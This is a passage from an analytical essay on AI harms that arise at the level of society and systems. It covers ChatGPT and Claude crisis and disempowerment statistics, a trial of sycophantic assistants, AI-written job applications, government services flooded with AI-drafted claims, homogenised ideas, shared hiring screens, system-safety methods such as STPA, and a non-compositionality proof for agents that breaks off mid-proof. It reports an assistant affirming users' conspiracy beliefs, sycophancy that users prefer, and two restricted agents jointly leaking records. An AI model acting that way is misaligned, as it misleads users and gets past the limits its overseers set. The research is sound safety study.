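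*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025. With 800 million users, OpenAI's estimates would correspond to 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with indicators of suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI warns that detecting such rare conversations means tolerating some false positives. Suppose only 2 in 10,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector found all of them but also wrongly flagged another 5 in 10,000. It would flag 0.07% of users, the same as OpenAI's estimate, but most of the people it flagged would have shown no such signs.

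The figures show that a very large number of people may depend on how ChatGPT responds at a dangerous moment. Even if the percentages were accurate, they would not measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Some people turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, and a good answer may help them. Estimating the harm caused by use would require knowing how the same people would have fared without it.

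OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced responses that fell short of its own guidelines by 65 to 80% in these kinds of conversation. That is a large improvement in the model's responses, but OpenAI did not measure what happened to users afterwards. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated tests rated the new model's responses 92% compliant, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI cautions that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic, so it would be a mistake to multiply the remaining 8% by the number of users.

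Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call an interaction disempowering if it moves a person towards false beliefs about reality, value judgments that are not authentically their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Since a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential was most common for distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude emphatically agreed that a user was the target of a conspiracy.

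The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become actual, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted value judgments. They checked conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so these figures don't mean that 48 of every 76 severe cases became actual.

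The researchers think the rates of actual distortion are probably lower bounds, because many users would never return to tell Claude about their regret. This is plausible, but a language model did the classification, and its false positives could make the rates too high. In validation, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is less impressive on a scale with only four levels. Even the actual cases do not prove that Claude caused the users' actions, since a man who believed that his neighbours were spying on him might have confronted them anyway.

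Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest potential for disempowerment. About 8% of them had at least moderate potential, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development. Some users also accepted complete scripts for job applications and interviews without changing them. Whether this disempowered them depends on if the scripts expressed what they wanted to say.

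The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not show whether the same people became more dependent over several weeks. But in most groups of conversations with potential for distorted beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation continued. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was newer models, greater willingness to confide in Claude, or a change in who left ratings.

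### Trials that follow people over time

Randomised trials can separate the effect of an assistant from the reasons people use it. Li and colleagues describe one by Fang and colleagues, who assigned people to different kinds of chatbot interaction and conversation for four weeks. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to do worse, but the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so extra use may not have been the cause.

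In early 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). They assigned some participants to a sycophantic assistant, which affirmed their views, and others to a neutral or a challenging one. These participants had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A fourth group had no assigned conversations with an AI.

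People with the sycophantic assistant reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though this was a planned exploratory result. They spent no less time with other people, and their emotional well-being did not differ. The gap between how inclined they were to seek advice from friends and family and how inclined they were to seek it from the assistant was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. This was the only statistically significant effect among the trial's four main outcomes. The other three were how well participants felt other people understood them, their intellectual humility and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

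The trial is better evidence of harm from repeated use than any count of troubled users, but its scope is narrow. It mainly compared two styles of assistant, so it does not show that people would have been better off without an assistant. The researchers told a 2024 model to be sycophantic and chose topics on which agreement might be unwise. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether the small effects would grow or fade.

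Users may not object to such effects. In a separate experiment by the same team, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three styles chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Sharma and colleagues also found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. A developer who relied on ratings to detect gradual harm might therefore encourage it.

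Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users. The greater inclination to seek advice from AI was not concentrated among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. This is some evidence for the broad shift that concerned Rose, in which protecting only vulnerable users would leave most of the effect in place. But a trial of this size could easily miss a small group who changed much more than the rest.

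## Uses that help each person and leave the group worse off

An assistant can help every one of its users, vulnerable or not, and still leave them all worse off than if nobody had it. This is the hardest case for user-centred safety, because an evaluator could measure each user's benefit perfectly and be wrong about whether the assistant does more good than harm.

### Plus one each, minus nine for everyone

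Suppose 10,001 people each use an assistant in a way that benefits the user by 1 unit and harms every other person by 0.001 units. Each person gains 1 unit from their own use and loses 10 from the other 10,000 people's use, for a net loss of 9. An evaluator who counts only the assistant's effect on its user will record a gain of 1 every time.

A person who gives up the assistant loses her gain of 1 and still bears the harm of 10, so she falls from minus 9 to minus 10. Economists call this a social dilemma. Each person does better by acting one way, whatever the others do, but everyone would do better if they all acted the other way.

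Plus 1 and minus 9 are both correct, but they apply to different decisions. Someone deciding whether to use the assistant should take other people's behaviour as given, which gives plus 1 for her. A developer deciding whether to release it to everyone should compare a world in which everyone uses it with one in which nobody does, which gives minus 9.

Unlike the case of the employer who starts to skim after 200 applications, this one has no threshold. The first use already gives 1 to the user and takes 10 from other people. But the net effect depends on the size of the group. Among 501 people, each use would take only 0.5 in total from the others, and everyone would be better off. The break-even point is 1,001 people. The same use, with an identical transcript, could therefore be beneficial in a village and harmful in a city.

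A reductionist about harm can accept all of this, since the loss consists of 10,001 individual losses of 9. But the example stipulates that the small costs are real and add up. In practice, a study would fail to detect a cost of 0.001. The arithmetic shows that evidence about users cannot settle the matter by itself, but it does not show that any real assistant has a net effect of minus 9 per person.

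*The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), by the economist Alfred Kahn, describes how people can reach such a result without choosing it. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers preferred a car, bus or plane for most journeys, and the railway eventually withdrew its passenger service. But the train had been the only reliable way in or out of town in all weathers. Each traveller had chosen only how to make one journey, and nobody had asked them whether they would pay to keep the railway.

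Even if the loss of the line is regrettable, closing it was a mistake only if the travellers together would have paid enough to keep it open. The same test applies to the job-application assistant. Each applicant can decide whether to get help with one letter, but not whether to look for work in a market where everyone has such help.

### What employers learned from a letter

A good letter helps an applicant partly by making her look better than her rivals. If 100 people compete for ten jobs, their average chance is one in ten. An applicant who is alone in using the assistant might raise her chance to 15%, which would lower the chance of each of the other 99 by about 0.05 percentage points. If everybody uses it, the average is still one in ten, however good the letters are.

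*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports a large randomised experiment on an online labour market. Jobseekers who received algorithmic help with their writing were about 8% more likely to find work, and employers seemed no less satisfied with them. This is good evidence that the help benefits individual jobseekers, but it doesn't show how many of the extra hires came at the expense of applicants without help. Finding that out would require a trial designed to detect displacement.

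If AI-written cover letters only helped applicants outrank one another, the gains would roughly cancel out once everyone used them. They do more damage if employers had been learning something from the letters. Since Michael Spence's work in 1973, economists have used the word "signal" for an act that takes effort or money and reveals a hidden quality. If a tailored letter takes effort, and the effort comes more easily to people who would do the job well, an employer can learn about an applicant's ability from her letter even if the job involves no writing. The employer learns much less once anyone can produce such a letter in seconds.

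Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this in *Making Talk Cheap* with data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small digital jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. The data included the text of each application, the price, the employer's choice and, in most cases, how long the freelancer had spent on the application.

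A language model scored how well each proposal fitted the job on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had understood the task and avoided boilerplate. Tailoring counted for more than general polish, and proposals copied almost word for word from an earlier one got no credit for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

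Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired by as much as cutting her price by about $26. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to write a better-tailored one, and this held when the researchers compared proposals by the same worker. Hired workers with better-tailored proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Even then, the signal didn't take much effort to send, since the average worker spent only about a minute and a half reading the job post and replying.

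In April 2023 the website introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Proposals written with it later scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. By 2024, improving a proposal by one standard deviation was worth about $15 to a worker, down from about $26, and a better proposal no longer predicted a well-finished job. Time spent on the application still predicted one, but workers who spent longer with the AI tool produced less tailored proposals, so employers could no longer tell from the text who had made an effort.

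Applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and the chance that any one application would succeed fell by more than half. Galdin and Silbert do not claim that AI caused the whole increase. Their before-and-after comparison best supports the narrower claim that employers came to rely less on the text. Average scores rose sharply when the website launched its tool, even after the researchers controlled for fixed differences between workers.

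The records do not contain workers' ability, so the researchers used a model to infer it from the prices and effort that workers chose before ChatGPT. To find out who gained and who lost, they then simulated the same market with proposals that take no effort to write and reveal nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Workers as a group lost 4% of their surplus (what they gain from the market after their costs), even though they no longer spent time writing. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages roughly made up for weaker hires. Total surplus fell by 1%.

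All the figures in that paragraph come from the simulation, which probably overstates the loss from this cause. It removes the whole signal, whereas in 2024 a better proposal still had more than half its former value in dollars. The simulation also keeps the number of applicants at its level before ChatGPT, so it leaves out any extra work of sorting through twice as many proposals.

The simulated market is a milder and less clear-cut case than the arithmetic example. Workers lose on average, but the least able gain, and some readers will think that fair. The size of the loss also depends on the fact that abler workers in this market tended to have higher costs and so could not simply compete on price. Galdin and Silbert suggest that where jobs are easier to find, applicants might use a language model to explain what kind of work they want and so be better matched to jobs. Freelance coding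 jobs paying $30 to $250 are a small part of the labour market, and employers filling permanent posts can interview applicants.

### Institutions built for human-scale input

Unlike an employer, who can stop reading letters, a court has to keep reading claims. If a court can decide 1,000 cases a month and starts to receive 1,100, it will be 1,200 cases behind after a year, and each new claimant will wait more than a month longer. A claimant whose assistant helped her file may still be glad she filed.

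In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Li and colleagues (2026) include such cases in a general argument about sociopolitical risks. They define these as threats to a society's capacity to articulate its interests and realise them through institutions. They argue that these risks come from widespread deployment rather than individual outputs, and can arise with AI's current capabilities. The risks include government agencies flooded with "paralyzing volumes of input", concentrated control of infrastructure, and public debate reduced to artificial agreement.

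These uses can harm the group because AI makes it easier to do something that was always allowed. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that anyone could always have submitted hundreds of comments or filings, but it took so much time, money or labour that hardly anyone did. Agencies planned their staffing around this practical limit without having to enforce it.

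Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for evidence in 12 countries. With the help of language models, they listed 2,288 public services and procedures that might be affected. They kept a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to make applying easier, evidence of a change in demand, and a government body or reputable source that attributed the change to AI. This left 84 cases in 11 countries, and officials themselves had made the attribution in 58 of those cases.

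In 87% of the cases, the cause was legally sophisticated text that was easy to produce, which people then submitted by hand. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. Some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most people in the dataset were acting in good faith, but a few cases involved organised campaigns or attempts to obtain disability benefits with fake medical certificates.

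This evidence is suggestive, and Schmitz and colleagues say it supports no causal or quantitative claim about AI. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the surges in those figures began before ChatGPT. Officials may also blame AI for delays that have other causes. The effects so far have been moderate, and the researchers think operational collapse is unlikely.

It is also hard to say how much of the extra work counts as harm. Complicated forms keep some people from claiming what the law entitles them to, and some governments tolerate or even deliberately maintain the forms for that reason. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If an assistant helps people who would otherwise have given up, their claims will strain the budget. The delay to other claimants is a real externality, but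 the remedy might be more staff rather than fewer claims.

Fees and other obstacles are much quicker to introduce, however. Governments had responded with such obstacles in 14 of the cases. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Such measures will probably work, at least against large numbers of requests, but they deter poorer people and those with few digital skills more than others. People who have never used an assistant could also have to pay a fee because others did.

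### Better stories that resemble one another

A use of AI can also help each person while making the group's work less varied. In an early experiment, reported in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some wrote unaided, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories, at first without knowing how they had been written.

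In a study by Doshi and Hauser, raters scored stories by writers with access to five AI ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people who wrote alone. Usefulness included such things as whether a publisher could develop the story into a book. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained most. But stories by writers with AI ideas resembled one another more than stories by people who wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma.

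Later work has both supported and limited the result. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed several earlier experiments and found that people with access to ChatGPT produced a less varied set of ideas. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues showed more than 800 participants ideas from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ideas from AI. By contrast, a large share of AI ideas in this study made the collection more diverse, though it did not make individual ideas more creative.

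Wan and Kalman adapted Doshi and Hauser's design in *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation* (2025). They drew the plot ideas from ten AI "personas" with different backgrounds and tastes, and the resulting stories were as varied as stories that people wrote without AI. So the loss of variety seems to depend on how an assistant supplies ideas, which a developer can change. But a developer who looked at one story at a time would have no reason to change it, because the AI's ideas made each story better.

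None of these experiments measured a loss of welfare. A person who reads one short story is better off with a slightly better one, and the raters saw too few stories to grow tired of the similarity. The similarity could leave an editor who reads 500 submissions worse off, or people who read such stories for many years, but the experiments included no such readers.

Hao, Xu and colleagues studied variety on a much larger scale in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Nature, 2026). They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading research projects 1.4 years earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and scientists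 who followed up on it engaged 22% less with one another's work.

The study's definition of AI covers decades of machine learning, so these are not mainly effects of chatbots. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may also have adopted AI sooner, in which case part of their advantage would have existed without it. For science as a whole, the study shows less variety and less interaction, but it does not show less progress. Concentrating on fewer topics could even be right if those topics have good enough data to make progress.

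Suppose ten teams are looking for a treatment, each by a different method with an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Now suppose an assistant points them all towards the same method, which has a 30% chance of success but works for all of them or for none. Each team has improved its odds, but the chance that patients get a treatment has fallen to 30%. Less variety causes this loss only if one success is enough for everybody and the teams fail together. Neither Doshi and Hauser nor Hao and colleagues tested those conditions. Models of "knowledge collapse" also assume that people go on to learn from the narrowed supply of knowledge.

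Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that AI safety should treat the loss of variety as a central concern. Rare cases can carry unusual information or high stakes, and groups that appear seldom in the training data are the first to disappear when a model favours its most common patterns. In a small experiment, Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse. Unless the opening marked the nurse as a man, the model by default wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. A reviewer should pass every story about a female nurse, since nothing is wrong with any one of them and the pattern appears only across many stories.

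Rios-Sialer's experiment used one model and one prompt, mainly to illustrate a way of measuring variety, and it cannot show that anybody was harmed. Earlier studies cited in the paper are more awkward for narrow safety work, because they found that training models to be helpful and harmless made their outputs less diverse. If those findings hold, developers who correct one bad answer at a time may also be narrowing the whole range of answers.

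### When employers share a screen

Employers, like applicants, can use AI, in their case to decide which applications a person will read. This creates a different danger, called monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make the same mistakes. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop that every farmer grows. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can cause harm even without a shared failure of this kind, and even if it is more accurate than what it replaced.

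In their model, two employers hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each uses either its own human reviewer or a ranking program available to both. The first employer hires the top candidate on its ranking, and the second hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If both use the program, they have the same ranking, so the second employer gets no fresh opinion about the candidates the first passed over.

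This can outweigh greater accuracy. Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two equally ordinary. A human reviewer ranks the excellent one first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. The program ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%.

| Employers' methods | Chance that each employer hires her | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own reviewers | 40.6% | 81.25% |
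| One uses the program, one a reviewer | 47.5% with the program, 37.5% with the reviewer | 85% |
| Both use the program | 40% | 80% |

Each employer is better off using the program, whatever the other does. If its rival uses a reviewer, switching to the program raises an employer's chance from 40.6% to 47.5%. If its rival has already switched, doing the same raises it from 37.5% to 40%. So both switch, and both end up slightly worse off, at 40% instead of 40.6%. A vendor who tested the program for one customer would truthfully report an improvement.

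The loss in this example is small, and an accurate enough program would remove it. If the program ranked the excellent candidate first more than 62.5% of the time and split its mistakes evenly, both employers would do better by sharing it than by using separate reviewers. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the paradox can occur under fairly general assumptions about how rankings go wrong, but not that it occurs in any actual labour market. They measured welfare by the quality of the people hired, so their result concerns employers; the same number of applicants get jobs either way.

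For applicants, who bears the errors matters more than the error rate. Suppose a qualified woman applies to ten employers, each of which uses its own screen and wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Then all ten employers adopt the same better screen, which wrongly rejects only 5%. Because this screen gives her the same answer every time, the chance that all ten reject her rises to one in twenty.

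The shared screen still makes half as many mistakes. If a million qualified applicants each applied to all ten employers, the separate screens would produce about a million wrongful rejections, an average of about one per person, and almost certainly nobody would be rejected everywhere. The shared screen would produce 500,000, all for the same 50,000 people. An auditor who examined one employer would see that its error rate had fallen from 10% to 5%, but could not see that every other employer had also rejected the same qualified applicants.

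Human recruiters' decisions are correlated too. If 2% of qualified people had something in their history that put off every recruiter, such as a long illness, at least that many would be shut out everywhere even without a shared model. A fair assessment would compare the correlation that a shared model creates with the correlation that shared prejudice created before. Monoculture can also benefit applicants. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg modelled a market with many employers and found that a shared evaluation matched more applicants to the employers they liked best. It also reduced the advantage of people who could send more applications, because each extra application no longer gave them another independent chance.

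Employers can avoid the problem by buying from different companies only if those companies' models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

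Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. Part of the similarity may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more likely than others to mislead people as well as models. Models that tend to choose the same wrong answer in a test also won't necessarily tend to reject the same applicant.

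Kim and colleagues partly closed that gap by having models rate CVs and using the ratings to simulate a labour market. The effects of correlated ratings broadly matched the predictions of monoculture theory. But the employers and their hiring decisions were simulated, so it is still unknown how many people shared screening has shut out of work.

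## Why safe components do not guarantee a safe system

An auditor who tests a shared screening tool at one employer at a time may never notice that all the employers reject the same people. Engineers faced similar problems with aircraft and power stations long before anyone used language models. They developed system safety, the discipline that controls hazards across a whole sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it works. Specialists in the field hold that safety is an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole system and cannot be determined by examining its parts separately.

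An engineer can work out an aircraft's weight by adding up the weights of its parts, but the safety of a patient's medicines is often emergent, meaning that it can't be determined by checking each medicine separately. Nitrates, which treat angina, and sildenafil, which treats erectile dysfunction, may each be safe for a man, but together they can lower his blood pressure dangerously. A pharmacologist can explain exactly why this happens, but she has to study the two drugs together.

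### Reliable parts, unsafe whole

A part is reliable if it meets its specification. A system is safe if it avoids losses that the people affected consider unacceptable. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and pioneer of system safety, argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this and six more of her lessons to AI.

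One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators concluded that, most likely, sensors in the lander's legs produced a brief signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs had unfolded as planned, engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, and the software had followed its written requirements, which did not mention the problem.

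A system can also be safe even if one of its parts often goes wrong. Dobbe gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. A wrong forecast may be expensive, but pilots get new measurements during the flight and train for sudden changes in the weather. His example of reliability without safety is accurate face recognition used by people who want to persecute a minority. This is less useful here than the Mars lander, which nobody misused, because narrow safety work already covers deliberate misuse.

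Reliability still matters. Leveson thinks it was a good guide to safety when most accidents began with a broken part. It became a worse guide as engineers put more software into machines, because software can do exactly what it was designed to do and still be wrong for the situation.

### Accidents as failures of control

After an accident, people usually look for a root cause and the chain of events that followed from it. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla explained that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky, so the brakes were not applied. This may describe the last few seconds accurately. The US National Transportation Safety Board also acknowledged human error, but it found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods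 and that the car's designers had not built the system to recognise a lorry crossing its path.

Leveson treats such an accident as a failure of control. The people who design, run and regulate a system have to keep it within constraints, for instance that no driver depends on Autopilot to detect something it cannot. They can enforce a constraint through physical design, training, rules, inspections, or a workplace culture in which people report problems. Accidents happen when these controls together are too weak, even if nothing has broken.

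Anyone who controls a process needs four things: a goal that includes the safety constraints, some way to affect the process, information about its current state, and an accurate model of how it behaves. Leveson argues that many accidents happen because that model is wrong. Dobbe applies the four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, using a risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Officials had plenty of power to act, but they had no adequate model of what a false accusation would do to a family and no safeguard to stop it. Many families went deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

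Controls can also weaken gradually, as the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described an organisation as operating within three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, overloads its staff or has an accident. Managers try to keep costs down to avoid bankruptcy, while staff look for ways to reduce their workload. Both pressures tend to push the organisation towards an accident, and people often cannot tell how close they are to one. Skipping one safeguard usually has no visible effect because the others still work, so several departments may each drop one without knowing that others have done the same.

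The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the bridge had no indicator to warn the captain. Rasmussen traced the accident further back, to decisions made separately about the ship's design, the harbour, the loading and the timetable. The people who made these decisions were each trying to do their own job efficiently, and none could easily see how the decisions would combine.

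Something similar could happen in a recruitment department. At first a recruiter reads every application that a screening tool rejects. When applications double, she reads one in ten, and after a year without complaints she stops reading them. But rejected applicants seldom know why they failed, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that the tool works well.

Such drift is much easier to recognise after an accident than before one, because most organisations cut some corners, usually without disaster. Rasmussen's account therefore explains accidents better than it predicts them.

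### A hazard analysis of hiring

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding weak controls before anything goes wrong, and wrote a handbook on it with John Thomas. An analyst could apply STPA's four steps to the job-application assistant and the employers who receive its letters.

The analyst begins by listing the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is that a good candidate misses a fair chance of a job, and another is that the employer hires someone who cannot do the work. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One hazard here is that the recruiter chooses people to interview from a ranking that no longer reflects candidates' ability. The analyst includes only states that someone within the system's boundary can do something about, so a national shortage of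 jobs would not count.

Next she draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what information comes back. For this example it might look like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The employer | Sets rules and orders audits | Audit reports and complaints |
| Recruiter | The screening tool | Sets the criteria and the number of interviews | A ranked list, and interviews with those at the top |
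| Screening tool | The pile of applications | Ranks them | Usually none |
| Applicant | The writing assistant | Supplies facts and asks for a letter | A draft |
| Writing assistant | The letter | Writes and revises it | The applicant's edits |

The analyst then asks when each control action would be unsafe. STPA lists four possibilities: someone takes the action when they should not, fails to take it when they should, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or stops too soon. For example, it is unsafe for the recruiter to keep following the tool's ranking for months after the letters have changed, or to check no low-ranked applicants during that time.

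Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. Suppose 200 people apply, half of whom would do the job well, and the recruiter interviews the 100 whom the tool ranks highest. While everyone writes their own letter, the letters contain some information about ability, and 80 of those 100 are good candidates. Then half of the good candidates and half of the others start using the assistant, and the tool ranks every assisted letter above every unassisted one. The 100 people who used the assistant now get all the interviews, and only 50 of them are good candidates, which is no better than if the recruiter had chosen at random. For the 50 good candidates who still write their own letters, the chance of an interview falls from 80% to zero.

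Separate tests of the parts would miss this. The assistant passes because each letter is true and helps the person who sends it. The screening tool passes if its supplier tests it on letters written without the assistant, since 80 of its top 100 are still good candidates. The recruiter has followed her instructions. The regulator compares interview rates by sex and ethnicity and finds no difference if every group uses the assistant equally often.

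The recruiter never meets the applicants whom the tool ranks low, so she gets no feedback about them and may think that this year's applicants are simply worse. She could get that feedback by interviewing a few applicants chosen at random. If they do as well as the top-ranked ones, the ranking has stopped working. These interviews would take time, and Rasmussen's account suggests that they would be among the first things she dropped in a busy month.

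A better test, using current letters, would reveal the problem. But to know that it needed new letters, the supplier would have to know that applicants had started using an assistant, which is a fact about the system around the tool.

STPA shows how a loss could happen but does not estimate how probable it is. Galdin and Silbert found that a better proposal stopped predicting a well-finished job, which makes this scenario plausible, but the scenario's numbers are invented.

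### STPA on three AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried the method on three kinds of AI. The first was a simple statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be getting sepsis. The second was a learning algorithm, under development in Canada, that adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin without human approval. The third was image generators used by artists who draw storyboards for videos. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15.

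The sepsis alert provides the clearest example of a hazard that a test of the model would miss. An audit could find the model's accuracy acceptable, yet a doctor who trusted it too much or misunderstood an alert could still misdiagnose a baby. The hospital's rules also affect the doctor's place in the control structure. She controls the use of the tool if she may ignore its alerts, but if the hospital requires her to act on every one, the tool in effect controls her, even though its developers describe it as decision support.

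Rismani and colleagues found that all four steps worked for AI but needed some changes. Traditional STPA mostly covers deaths, injuries and damage to property or the environment, so they had to add more disputed losses, such as loss of privacy, autonomy and creative diversity. Conventional STPA also assumes that a machine's abilities stay fixed, so they had to allow for updates after release, which can give a model new abilities that the existing safeguards do not cover. Some causes had little to do with the model. For instance, a person responsible for checking the training data might not have enough time before the launch.

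These case studies show that an analyst can use STPA on AI, but not that it prevents harm. The lead author carried out the analyses and her co-authors reviewed them, but the team did not compare the results with another method's. Different analysts might choose different losses or draw the system's boundary elsewhere. The method also describes every relationship as control and feedback, which fits an insulin pump better than colleagues who influence one another or decide together. Dobbe is one of the three authors, so the study is not an independent check on his wider argument about AI safety.

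### Dobbe's objections to the international report

Dobbe made that argument in his response to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. He accepted many of its conclusions, including that current technical methods cannot reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs. But he thought this should have prompted doubts about the report's whole approach to safety.

He objected first to where they drew the system's boundary. Their glossary describes a system as one or more models together with other components, such as an interface or a content filter. This leaves out the user, the user's employer and the procedures they follow. An analyst who accepted this boundary could not find the hazard in the sepsis example, because her diagram would not include the doctor.

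Dobbe also argued that the report confuses safety with reliability. How consistently a model refuses certain requests is a measure of one component's reliability. Developers usually try to make refusals more consistent by adding filters or further training to a finished model. In system safety, engineers first identify what must not happen where people use the system, then derive the model's requirements from that.

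Perhaps his most practical complaint is about responsibility. The report discusses malfunctions that cause harm the user did not intend. Dobbe replied that once developers know about a type of malfunction, they can foresee the harm, whatever the user intends. For example, an applicant cannot be expected to know in which situations her assistant invents qualifications, but the assistant's developer may have measured this.

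He concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron or close to one. Developers cannot foresee every setting in which people will use such a system, and nobody fully understands how the largest models work. For safety-critical uses, he would often prefer a simpler model built for the task.

The report does recognise the need for system safety, which it describes as an approach that uses engineering and management to control hazards throughout a system's life, and that includes organisational structures and human factors. Dobbe found this encouraging, but he still objected that the idea appears in neither the executive summary nor the recommendations, and that the report concentrates on technical methods. This is a reasonable criticism of emphasis, but the disagreement is smaller than the title of his response, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, suggests.

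He also goes too far when he says that nobody can make any claim about safety without a context of use. If careful tests show that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, that result is useful in almost every setting. His point is much stronger for harms that depend on what other people do with the output. The developer of a writing assistant cannot draw the control structure of every employer that receives its letters, though each employer could draw its own. His preference for simpler models suits the sepsis alert but would not help much with the applicants, who chose a general assistant because it can do many things.

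### Two safe agents and one forbidden result

Companies now combine AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, and let them pass work to one another. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that testing such agents separately cannot guarantee that they are safe together.

An employer might have two agents. One can read applicants' medical records but cannot send anything outside the company, and the other can send messages outside the company but cannot read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can if they are able to talk to each other.

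The proof has the same form. Call the two capabilities u₁ and u₂, and the forbidden result f. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Let cl(A) stand for everything that an agent, or a group of agents, can reach if it starts with the set of capabilities A. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which does not contain f.
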